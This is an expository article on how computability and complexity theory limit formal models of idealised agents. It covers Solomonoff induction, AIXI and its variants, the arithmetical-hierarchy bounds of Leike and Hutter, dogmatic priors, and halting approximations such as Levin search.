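# Computational complexity limits on formal models of rational agents, and why firm claims about them are hard to make

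## What are idealised agents, and what does it mean for computation to limit them?

An idealised agent is a mathematical description of a reasoner or decision-maker that specifies what it believes and how it acts in every situation, without limiting the time or memory it may use to work this out. The two best-known examples are Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting sequences that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, and AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Computability theory is the study of what programs can compute at all, and complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory they need. Both fields have theorems about how closely a real machine could follow such an ideal, though some of these theorems are much firmer than others.

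Much of the interest in idealised agents comes from agent foundations, which seeks mathematical theories of reasoning, decision and agency, largely for AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Alignment has no settled paradigm, and *My research agenda in agent foundations* presents the field as one attempt to find one. An early programme came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, where Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that testing alone cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its designers, and that the designers also need an exact statement of the problem the system should solve. Solomonoff induction and AIXI partly provide such a statement by specifying what it would mean to learn about an unknown environment and to act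 well in it.

Models of idealised agents leave out limits on computation, even though those limits stop most programs from working. The usual defence of this is an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, since no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can build that tree, but designers of chess programs needed the idea of it before they could think about shortcuts. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came forty-six years after Shannon's paper. *MIRI's Approach*, a post on the institute's blog, argues more generally that anyone who cannot say how to write a program for a hypothetical computer the size of Jupiter probably isn't ready to write a practical version either.

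Ideal play in chess is easier to approximate than AIXI, because it is computable and looking a few moves ahead already captures some of it. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis under Hutter, Legg (2008) called the practical methods that researchers had drawn from the theory of AIXI "a mere shadow of their original founding theory". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Legg, still found practical algorithms that scale elusive. Either researchers have not yet found the right shortcuts or none exist, and only theorems about computation can distinguish these possibilities.

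### Solomonoff induction

A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, follows a finite set of rules to read and write symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape. Turing machines can carry out any computation that an ordinary programming language can express. A universal machine is a fixed Turing machine that can run any program. When given a description of another machine followed by that machine's input, it produces the same output as that machine. The theory fixes one universal machine $U$ and measures the length of each program for $U$ in bits.

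The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and then halts. A string of a million 1s has very low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity near a million, because no program much shorter than the record outputs it. Switching to a different universal machine changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs.

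Solomonoff's idea was to treat every program as a hypothesis about where the data come from, and to trust short programs more. The Solomonoff prior gives a string $x$ the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ and $U(p)=x*$ means that the output of $p$ begins with $x$. Equivalently, $M(x)$ is the chance that the universal machine prints $x$ first when coin flips supply its program. A technical condition, that no valid program is the beginning of another, keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. To predict the next bit after $x$, one divides: the probability of a 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

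For example, suppose the bits so far rule out every program except two, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which add up to 5/32, and dividing each by the total gives 0.8 and 0.2. If the 3-bit program prints a 1 next and the 5-bit program prints a 0, the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.8. If the next bit is actually a 0, the 3-bit program is ruled out and the 5-bit program gets all the weight.

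In the real prior, infinitely many programs remain at every stage, and some of them print the observed bits and then run forever without printing another. Their weight counts towards $M(x)$ but towards neither $M(x0)$ nor $M(x1)$, so the probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a function a semimeasure. The first difficulty in computing $M$ is that no general method can tell a program that has stalled from one that is merely slow.

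If one could compute it, the predictor would be extraordinarily good. Let the true source be $\mu$, any probability distribution over sequences that some program can calculate, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program that specifies it. Let $S_t$ be the expected squared gap between the predicted and the true probability at step $t$. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} S_t \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

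The sum is finite even though the sequence is infinite. For a source that takes 100 bits to specify, the total is at most about 35, so the expected squared error can exceed 0.01 on fewer than 3,500 steps. Legg states the theorem for a weighted mixture of a very broad class of sources. This mixture stays within a constant factor of $M$, and the bound for $M$ itself shifts by a constant.

The mixture contains $\mu$ with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so it gives every string at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the string's probability under $\mu$. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, call this property dominance and identify it as the key to the strong convergence results. The proof uses it to bound the total squared error, which is at most half the expected logarithm of the ratio of the probability under $\mu$ to the probability under the mixture. Dominance ensures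 that this logarithm never exceeds $K(\mu)\ln 2$. The proof places no limit on the number of computation steps.

The prior also depends on the universal machine. Sunehag and Hutter show how the choice of code affects belief, using the example of a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. A code that first separates fruit from vegetables gives the apple a probability of 1/4, while a code with one letter per object gives it 1/3. The priors from two universal machines differ by at most a constant factor, and enough data will make the effect of that factor negligible, but early predictions can still differ a lot.

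### AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. AIXI also acts, and its actions affect what it sees next. In each cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$, until its lifetime ends at cycle $m$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

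The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of every program $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, outputs exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes this as a generalisation of $M$ that includes actions. AIXI learns because programs that conflict with what has already happened contribute nothing. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end. Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages over what the environment might send back, and each $\max$ picks the best action available at that point. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees each response before choosing again. The $\arg\max$ returns the action for the current cycle.

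Suppose AIXI has one cycle remaining and is choosing between left and right using the two programs from before. Under the 3-bit program, which has weight 0.8, going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing. Under the 5-bit program, which has weight 0.2, left earns nothing and right earns 5. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 1.0 for right, so AIXI goes right, even though it considers the 5-bit program less likely.

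AIXI is optimal only on average. Genewein and colleagues state that no other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI may still do badly in a particular environment. Legg gives Hutter's example of two unmarked doors, one leading to endless reward and the other to none, with no way back. An agent that knows the environment picks the right door, but AIXI has to guess. So does any other agent without that knowledge, because the right choice becomes wrong if what lies behind the doors is swapped.

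Even where mistakes are reversible, learning to act is harder than learning to predict. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's longer treatment of the theory, the best bound on AIXI's errors that one can expect from $K(\mu)$ alone is $2^{K(\mu)}$. An environment that rewards only one button out of a million takes only about 20 bits to specify on top of the fixed rules, but an agent may have to press nearly all the buttons before finding the right one. Solomonoff's bound for a 20-bit source is about 7. The two bounds measure different things (wrong actions and squared error), but the first grows exponentially with complexity and the second linearly. These errors result from limited information and occur even with unlimited computation. Limits on computation are an additional constraint.

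### No program, or no fast program

A function is computable if some program halts on every input and gives the correct value. Turing showed that some functions are uncomputable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a program, the tester, could do this. Another program could then run the tester on its own code, loop forever if the result is "halts", and stop if the result is "loops". Either result would be wrong, so no such tester can exist.

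Kolmogorov complexity has the same difficulty. To confirm that a 100-bit program is the shortest description of $x$, one must rule out every shorter program, including those still running. Running every program for longer turns up shorter descriptions, so one can approximate $K(x)$ from above, but without knowing when the estimate has become exact. Logicians rank uncomputable problems in the arithmetical hierarchy by how many levels of halting oracle are needed to solve them.

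Being uncomputable and being too slow to compute are separate problems for AIXI, though they are often treated as one. Replacing the set of all programs in Hutter's formula with a short list of fast ones makes the formula computable, because a program can go through every sequence of actions and responses and take the best. But with 4 actions, 10 possible responses and 20 cycles to go, there are $40^{20}$ sequences, about $10^{32}$, so this method would be far too slow.

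The size of a brute-force search does not show that every method would take too long. If the list contains a single environment, with 50 states that the agent can see, a textbook method that works backwards from the final cycle finds the same best action in about 40,000 steps. Determining whether a faster method exists is usually much harder than calculating the size of a brute-force search. Genewein and colleagues separate uncomputability from complexity in their table of limits on superintelligence, listing the halting problem under logic and the classes P, NP and PSPACE under complexity theory. Uncomputability theorems need no unproved assumption, and no future algorithm can overturn them, but most claims that a computable problem has no fast algorithm still rest on a conjecture.

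Both kinds of claim concern infinitely many possible inputs. For any single question with a definite answer, some trivial program prints that answer, even if nobody knows which program it is. If AIXI has a fixed, finite lifetime and finitely many possible actions and responses, a finite table can list all its choices, and a program could in principle contain that table. A proof that AIXI is uncomputable therefore has to cover infinitely many situations, as when the agent's lifetime is infinite.

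### How theorists measure cost

Complexity theorists describe the time or memory an algorithm needs as a function of $n$, the size of the input. An algorithm takes polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. By convention this counts as fast, though an algorithm that took $n^{100}$ steps would be useless in practice. The basic complexity classes consist of yes/no problems, so a planning problem has to be phrased as a question such as "does some policy earn an expected reward of at least $v$?"

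| Class | Yes/no problems it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | those that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time | Does a road network connect two towns? |
| NP | those where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | 3SAT: can some choice of true and false values satisfy a given list of conditions? |
| PSPACE | those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in a board game that ends within $n$ moves? |
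| EXP | those that an algorithm can solve in time $2^{p(n)}$ for some polynomial $p$ | Can White force a win in chess on an $n \times n$ board, with no limit on the length of the game? |

In 3SAT each condition offers three alternatives, such as "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true". Each class in the table contains the one above it. Theorists have proved that P and EXP differ, so at least one of the three steps from P to EXP must lead to a larger class, but they don't know which. No one has ruled out that P equals NP, or even PSPACE.

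A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B would then solve A too, so B is at least as hard as A. For example, translating planning problems into 3SAT shows that planning is no harder than 3SAT, but planning could still be much easier. A problem is hard for a class, as in "NP-hard", if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and complete for the class if the problem is also in the class. 3SAT is NP-complete. EXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The same is true of NP-complete problems if P differs from NP, and of PSPACE-complete problems if P differs from PSPACE, neither of which has been proved.

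"NP-hard" also does not mean "takes exponential time". For a quarter of a century, many theorists assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat it as false after two disproofs by AI systems in October 2026. They rely instead on a weaker conjecture, which rules out only algorithms that run in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for some constant $\varepsilon>0$. Such lower bounds also weaken when a reduction enlarges the input. If a reduction squares the input size, a lower bound of about $2^n$ for 3SAT becomes one of only about $2^{\sqrt{N}}$ for the new problem, where $N$ is its input size.

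An upper bound is a proof that certain resources suffice to solve a problem, and one algorithm is enough to establish it. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm can solve the problem with fewer resources. Good lower bounds are rare because the proof must cover even algorithms nobody has thought of. Both kinds of bound usually describe what happens as $n$ grows without limit, which can mislead in either direction. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates when one of the new algorithms would start to outperform older ones. On general formulas, no algorithm of its type improves on the best older method below about $2^{6000}$ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The new algorithms disproved the conjecture without making any 3SAT solver faster in practice.

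Most hardness theorems are worst-case results, which show that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, though these may be rare or contrived. Average-case hardness is a stronger property. It means that a problem is hard on a non-negligible share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Cryptography relies on average-case hardness in the form of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on average. Although 3SAT is NP-complete, engineers run 3SAT-type solvers on enormous formulas from chip design every day. Genewein and colleagues likewise note that the complexity limits in their own table are often worst-case bounds, and that approximate solutions often do well in practice with far less computation.

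Accepting an approximate answer only sometimes removes the difficulty. Random guessing satisfies seven eighths of the conditions in a 3SAT problem on average, since a condition on three different variables fails only one time in eight. But Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven eighths is NP-hard, even when all the conditions can hold at once. For agents, the usual approximation is an ε-optimal policy, whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible. This is a much stronger guarantee than the one available for Kolmogorov complexity, where the guesses converge on the right value but with no guarantee at any point that they are within a given ε of it.

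## How far from computable are Solomonoff induction and AIXI?

Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI only as uncomputable, as most summaries do, but uncomputability comes in degrees. Some uncomputable quantities can be approximated as closely as anyone likes, given enough time, while for others no program can even produce a series of guesses that converges on the answer. Jan Leike and Hutter worked out where Solomonoff induction and AIXI fall on this scale in conference papers from 2015 and a journal version, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017). Roughly, they found that good approximations to both exist in principle. Exact versions of AIXI may be harder to compute, but their theorems leave open how much harder.

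### The arithmetical hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts yes/no questions by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in their definitions. For example, "Does program $p$ ever halt?" means "Is there a number $k$ such that $p$ halts within $k$ steps?", and a program can check whether $p$ does so for any given $k$. Logicians write Σ for a definition that begins with "there is" and Π for one that begins with "for every", followed by the number of alternating blocks of these phrases. A question is Δ at a given level if it has both a Σ and a Π definition at that level.

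| Level | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | a program can answer it | Does $p$ halt within 1,000 steps? |
| Σ₁ | there is a $k$ such that ... | Does $p$ ever halt? |
| Π₁ | for every $k$, ... | Does $p$ run forever? |
| Δ₂ | a program's guesses eventually settle on the answer | Does $p$ halt while $q$ runs forever? |
| Σ₂ | there is a $j$ such that for every $k$, ... | Does $p$ print only finitely many symbols? |
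| Π₂ | for every $j$ there is a $k$ such that ... | Does $p$ keep printing symbols forever? |
| Δ₃ | guesses settle, if the program may consult a halting oracle | Does $p$ keep printing forever while $q$ prints only finitely many symbols? |
| Σ₃ | there is an $i$ such that for every $j$ there is a $k$ such that ... | Does $p$ halt on all but finitely many inputs? |

An ordinary program can confirm every "yes" answer to a Σ₁ question if it runs long enough. A program with a halting oracle can do the same for Σ₂ questions, and each of the infinitely many further levels needs a stronger oracle. Mathematicians have proved that each level of this hierarchy is strictly larger than the one below it, whereas it is still unknown whether P, NP and PSPACE differ.

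Questions in Δ₂ are limit computable, which means that a program can guess an answer, change it finitely many times, and end up right, with no limit on the number of changes known in advance. For the example in the table, a program can begin by guessing "no", switch to "yes" if $p$ halts, and switch back to "no" if $q$ halts. It changes its guess at most twice, but while $q$ is still running nobody can tell whether the guess will change again. Δ₂ is the highest level that an ordinary program can reach by successive approximation. With the same method on the Π₂ example, each new symbol would count in favour of "yes" and each long wait without one in favour of "no", so the guesses might alternate forever.

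Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise nobody could approximate it in practice. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), some reflective oracles also meet this standard. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the oracle. The standard is weak, though, since even the halting problem meets it.

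### Solomonoff's prior and its variants

Leike and Hutter place a function such as $M$ in the hierarchy by asking how hard it is to tell whether $M(x)$ exceeds a given fraction. For $M$, this is a Σ₁ question. A program can run all other programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total once the output of a program $p$ begins with $x$. The total never falls, so if $M(x)$ is above the fraction, the total will eventually exceed the fraction too.

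$M$ is still uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute it. A second program could then print, at each step, whichever symbol is less likely under $M$. Each of these symbols would have a probability of at most one half, so the weight of the first $t$ symbols would be at most $2^{-t}$. But if the second program is 1,000 bits long, the weight of its output under $M$ is always at least $2^{-1000}$, which is a contradiction when $t$ reaches 1,001.

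Prediction needs the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, which is harder to approximate than $M$. The estimates of the numerator and the denominator both rise, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall. It converges, so the ratio is limit computable, but Leike and Hutter prove that no program can approximate the ratio steadily from below. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a related fact about such ratios follows from a similar argument, in which one builds a sequence to defeat the predictor.

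Two methods correct the shortfall that stalled programs leave in $M$'s predictions, and they differ greatly in computability. Solomonoff's own method rescales the probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1. The normalised prior is never smaller than $M$, so it keeps the dominance property and predicts just as well, and it remains limit computable. The measure mixture instead discards every program that eventually stalls. This requires knowing which programs print forever, the Π₂ example from the table.

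Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proves that the measure mixture is not limit computable, at least on a universal machine built for the purpose. This machine reserves certain codes for test programs. The $n$th test program prints a fixed opening and then another 0 each time one of an endless series of searches succeeds, so it prints forever only if the $n$th case of some Π₂ question has the answer "yes". All other programs come in pairs, where one prints the mirror image of the other's output, with 0s and 1s swapped. Each pair adds equally to the weight of the opening and the weight of its mirror image, so any difference between the two weights comes from the test program. A method for approximating the measure mixture in the limit would therefore also answer the Π₂ question in the limit, which is impossible for the question used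 in the proof.

### AIMU, AINU and AIXI

For agents, Leike and Hutter allow any environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Such an environment may stall, as a program can, and it then counts as having ended, so the agent receives nothing more. The sets of possible actions and responses are finite. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less, so the total stays finite even over an infinite future.

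AIMU is the agent that knows its true environment, which never ends. AINU also knows its environment, but that environment may end. AIXI does not know its environment and acts on a weighted mixture of all permitted environments. This mixture is also a permitted environment, so AIXI is AINU in that environment. An upper bound that holds for AINU in every environment therefore holds for AIXI, but a proof that AINU is hard in *some* environment does not show that AIXI is hard, because that environment may not be the mixture.

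The value of an action also has two definitions, which differ when an environment can end. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another earns 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. The recursive definition counts every reward when it arrives, so the agent takes the 1. The iterative definition counts only histories that continue to the horizon, so as the horizon goes to infinity the agent prefers the 0.01. Hutter originally used the iterative definition for AIXI with an infinite horizon. The journal version calls the recursive definition "arguably the correct one", since the iterative agent fails to maximise expected reward.

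How far AIXI is from computable depends partly on how we interpret a stalled program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument for interpreting it as the agent's death. They show that treating the missing probability as ignorance and assuming the worst also gives the recursive value, provided that rewards are never negative and can be 0.

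The table gives the bounds for an endless, discounted future. "Hard" for a level means that a program with access to the agent's choices could answer every question at that level.

| Object | Upper bound | Lower bound | Where the lower bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | Σ₁ | not Δ₁ | every universal machine |
| Predictions from $M$; normalised $M$ | Δ₂ | neither Σ₁ nor Π₁ | every universal machine |
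| Measure mixture | Π₂ | not Δ₂ | a specially built machine |
| Normalised measure mixture | Δ₃ | neither Σ₂ nor Π₂ | a specially built machine |
| AIMU, optimal | Δ₂ | none given | |
| AIMU, ε-optimal | Δ₁ | none needed | |
| AINU, optimal | Δ₃ | Π₂-hard | a specially built environment |
| AINU, ε-optimal | Δ₂ | Σ₁-hard | a specially built environment |
| AIXI, optimal | Δ₃ | not Δ₁ | every universal machine |
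| | | Σ₁-hard | a specially built machine |
| AIXI, ε-optimal | Δ₂ | Σ₁-hard | a specially built machine |
| Iterative AINU, optimal | Δ₄ | Σ₃-hard | a specially built environment |
| Iterative AINU, ε-optimal | Δ₃ | Π₂-hard | a specially built environment |
| Iterative AIXI, optimal | Δ₄ | Π₂-hard | a specially built machine |
| Iterative AIXI, ε-optimal | Δ₃ | Π₂-hard | a specially built machine |

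The firmest negative result is that AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Then we could write an environment that runs this program, gives a reward of 0 while the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI would learn to predict its rewards correctly in this environment, so its expected reward would fall towards 0. But the environment is computable, so AIXI's prior gives it some positive weight $w$, and evidence never reduces that weight because the environment's predictions are always correct. The expected reward for deviating is therefore always at least $w$. Once AIXI's expected reward falls below $w$, it should deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

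### Why an approximate AIXI is limit computable

The main positive result is that on every universal machine there is an ε-optimal AIXI that is limit computable. For a fixed history and candidate action, cutting the future off at some cycle $m$ and running the environment programs for a limited number of steps gives a lower bound on the weight of each possible continuation. Alternating sums and maxima then turn these weights into an estimate of future reward. A later cut-off or a longer run can only raise this estimate, because rewards are never negative and the recursive definition counts each one as it arrives. The expected value is this reward divided by the weight of the history so far, which can also only be estimated from below. The quotient of the two estimates may rise and fall, but it converges.

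Choosing an action takes one more step. A program that always named the action with the highest current estimate might never settle. If left and right are both worth exactly 0.5, their estimates could keep overtaking each other forever. The remedy is to ignore small differences. Suppose the program sticks with its current choice unless another action looks better by more than ε/2. Once every estimate is within ε/8 of the truth, each switch must lead to an action that really is better by at least ε/4. With finitely many actions this can happen only finitely often, and the final choice is within ε of the best. (Leike and Hutter round the values to a grid instead, for the same purpose.)

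Small losses could still add up over a long lifetime, so the tolerance has to shrink each cycle, for instance by half. Leike and Hutter note that the agent remains limit computable if the tolerance shrinks at any computable rate.

AIMU is easier to compute than AIXI because the size of the approximation error is known. Its environment never ends and has computable probabilities, so a program can ignore the distant future, calculate the rest to a chosen accuracy, and stop. An ε-optimal AIMU is therefore an ordinary computable agent. With a limit-computable AIXI, the computed choice for any given history eventually stops changing, but an agent that has to act now cannot know whether it already has.

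Exact optimality is harder to reach by this route because of ties. To follow a rule such as "go left if the two actions are equally good", a program has to determine whether two values are equal. If they are, no finite amount of computation will confirm it, since a tiny difference could always turn up later. This is why the upper bound for an optimal policy is one level higher than for an ε-optimal one.

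Leike and Hutter prove the matching lower bound for AINU by giving the agent two buttons. The second button gives a reward of 1 forever. The first gives the same reward if every one of infinitely many searches succeeds, and less otherwise. The buttons tie exactly when the answer to a Π₂ question is "yes". If the agent breaks ties by pressing the first button, its choices reveal the answer.

In this environment, however, an agent that always presses the second button is also optimal, and a one-line program can do that. The proof therefore shows only that a particular tie-breaking rule is hard to follow, not that every optimal policy is hard to compute. A construction in which either button can turn out to be the worse one would probably fix this, but the result would still be about AINU.

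### Is AIXI limit computable?

Leike and Hutter write in the abstract of the journal version that "AIXI is not limit computable, thus it cannot be approximated using finite computation", but the paper's theorems support a narrower claim.

The paper uses the recursive value throughout and proves an upper bound of Δ₃ for AIXI defined this way. It also proves that AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine and Σ₁-hard on one that it constructs. Neither lower bound rules out limit computability, since the halting problem is both Σ₁-hard and limit computable.

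The introduction bases the claim on ties, but the theorem about ties concerns AINU in the two-button environment. That construction doesn't obviously carry over to AIXI, because AIXI's mixture also gives some weight to every other environment. Unless those environments together happen to give the two buttons exactly equal value, they break the tie on which the proof depends.

One theorem does support the sentence, for the older, iterative definition of AIXI. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine on which an environment with large weight offers a choice between a reward of ½ forever and a reward of 1 for as long as an endless series of searches keeps succeeding. If a search fails, the environment ends, and under the iterative definition the rewards before that point don't count. The second option is therefore better only if every search succeeds, and whether they all do is a Π₂ question.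 The values of the two options always differ by more than 1/9, so the proof doesn't depend on ties, and even an agent within 1/9 of the optimum has to choose correctly. This shows that on this machine, with an endless future, iterative AIXI is not limit computable even approximately.

The history of the papers explains the mismatch. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) stated its main bounds for the iterative definition and introduced the recursive one near the end as an improvement. A theorem in that paper supported the sentence, though only for one machine. The journal version restated everything in terms of the recursive value and kept the sentence, but it softened another claim, from "upper and corresponding lower bounds" to lower bounds that correspond "in most cases". Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also states that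 AIXI is by default not limit computable, but its table gives AIXI a lower bound of only Σ₁.

So the upper and lower bounds for recursive AIXI don't match, and these theorems leave open whether an exactly optimal version is limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter have since strengthened a related result without closing this gap. They prove that if rewards are never negative and can be 0, the optimal value before any history has accumulated can be approximated from below, which is a stronger property than limit computability. They say this doesn't directly improve the result for ε-optimal AIXI, although it can help to prove that AIXItl, a version with limits on time and program length, converges.

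The lower bound for ε-optimal AIXI applies to agents that are nearly optimal after *every* history. On the machine built for the proof, after a signal that encodes a number $n$, one action gives a reward of ½ forever and the other gives a reward of 1 forever if program $n$ halts, so such an agent has to solve the halting problem. Near-optimality judged only from the start is much easier to achieve. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that on every universal machine, some computable policy comes as close as one likes to AIXI's expected reward at the outset. A finite table of AIXI's choices for the first $k$ cycles is enough, because discounting makes later rewards negligible, but the proof provides no method for filling in the table.

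### How much depends on the universal machine

Several of these lower bounds have been proved only for specially built universal Turing machines, and Leike and Hutter leave open whether they hold for all universal Turing machines. In Solomonoff induction, enough data eventually outweigh the choice of machine, but *Bad Universal Priors* shows that this is not true of AIXI.

The central example is Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, there is an environment, "hell", that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives reward 0 forever after the first departure from it. Some universal machine gives hell a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture a weight of 0.05. While the agent does nothing, both make the same predictions, so the odds stay at ten to one whatever the agent observes. Departing from the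 policy therefore leads to hell with probability 10/11, so its expected value is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If AIXI expects a value above 0.1 from doing nothing, it will do nothing.

No amount of experience corrects this, because AIXI could only get evidence against hell by taking the forbidden action. A predictor, by contrast, sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but generally not what would have happened if it had acted differently.

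If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy can be optimal. Leike and Hutter describe a machine whose programs begin with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, one bit per cycle. Every scrambling has the same weight, so all actions lead to the same results on average. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime.

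These examples undercut most of the senses in which AIXI is supposed to be optimal. AIXI is optimal on average only under the weights of its own universal machine. Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward under such weights. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value under another machine's weights. Even if AIXI is held fixed, some machine's weights give it a score near 0 while other policies score near 1.

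Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This holds on any universal machine, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. For any policy there are environments that reward exactly that policy and punish its rivals, so every policy is Pareto optimal, including doing nothing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a former conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, and gives the dogmatic prior as a case where AIXI keeps to a worse policy forever.

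AIXI may well behave sensibly on an ordinary universal machine, and it is reasonable to object that nobody would choose one that gives it the dogmatic prior. But there is no agreed definition of a natural universal machine, so no theorem separates the good machines from the bad. The objection that a machine is contrived applies equally to hardness results that hold only on specially constructed machines.

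Another response is to make the agent explore. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, gathers information whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time, and otherwise acts like AIXI. Under suitable discounting, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal: the average gap between its expected reward and the best possible one shrinks to 0 in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter prove that a version built from ε-optimal policies keeps this property and is limit computable, so it meets their standard for an ideal agent. The guarantee compares the agent only with the best that is still possible from its current position, so an agent can satisfy it even after an irreversible mistake.

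## What is lost when the ideal is replaced by a program that halts?

A real machine cannot wait for a limit-computable calculation to settle, but several programs keep part of the generality of Solomonoff induction or AIXI and still halt. Most of them have been proved optimal in some sense, though usually a narrower one than the word suggests, and the proofs tend to ignore constants so large that no computer could run the program. Legg proved that some loss is unavoidable, since every predictor that halts fails completely on some sequence hardly more complex than the predictor itself.

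### Levin search

Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a large number is one example, since multiplying them to check the answer takes almost no time. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method for all such problems. It runs every possible program side by side, gives each program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ bits a share $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the computing time, checks their outputs, and stops at the first correct answer. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time and a 20-bit program about a millionth.

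If a program $p$ can find and check an answer in $T$ steps, Levin search needs at most about $2^{\ell(p)} \cdot T$ steps. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) attributes this bound to Levin. The factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ does not depend on the size of the problem, so Levin search is optimal in the sense that it is slower than the best program by at most a fixed factor, even if nobody has discovered that program. If P equals NP, Levin search already finds solutions to solvable 3SAT problems in polynomial time.

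The fixed factor makes the guarantee nearly worthless in practice. If the best program is 100 bits long and takes one second, the bound is about $4 \times 10^{22}$ years. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and most useful programs are far longer.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, compares two versions of the search to show how much growth rates can leave out. SIMPLE gives every second step to the first program on a list, every second remaining step to the next, and so on, so the thousandth program gets one step in $2^{1000}$. SEARCH allocates time according to program length and gives the same program at least about one step in a million. Yet both have the same asymptotic running time, because SEARCH is itself on SIMPLE's list and therefore runs at a fixed rate, however slow. Theorists write $O(1)$ for any quantity that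 stays below a constant, even, as Hutter points out, one as large as $10^{42}$.

Levin search also needs a quick way to check answers, which many problems lack. To check the product of two large matrices, for example, the obvious method is to multiply them again. Hutter's own algorithm avoids this by searching for proofs. It spends 10% of its time looking for proofs that some program computes the required function within some time bound, 10% calculating those bounds for the input at hand, and 80% running whichever program has the best bound so far. On input $x$ it takes at most

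$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p\,\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

steps, where $p$ is any program with such a proof, $t_p(x)$ is its proven time bound, and $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate that bound.

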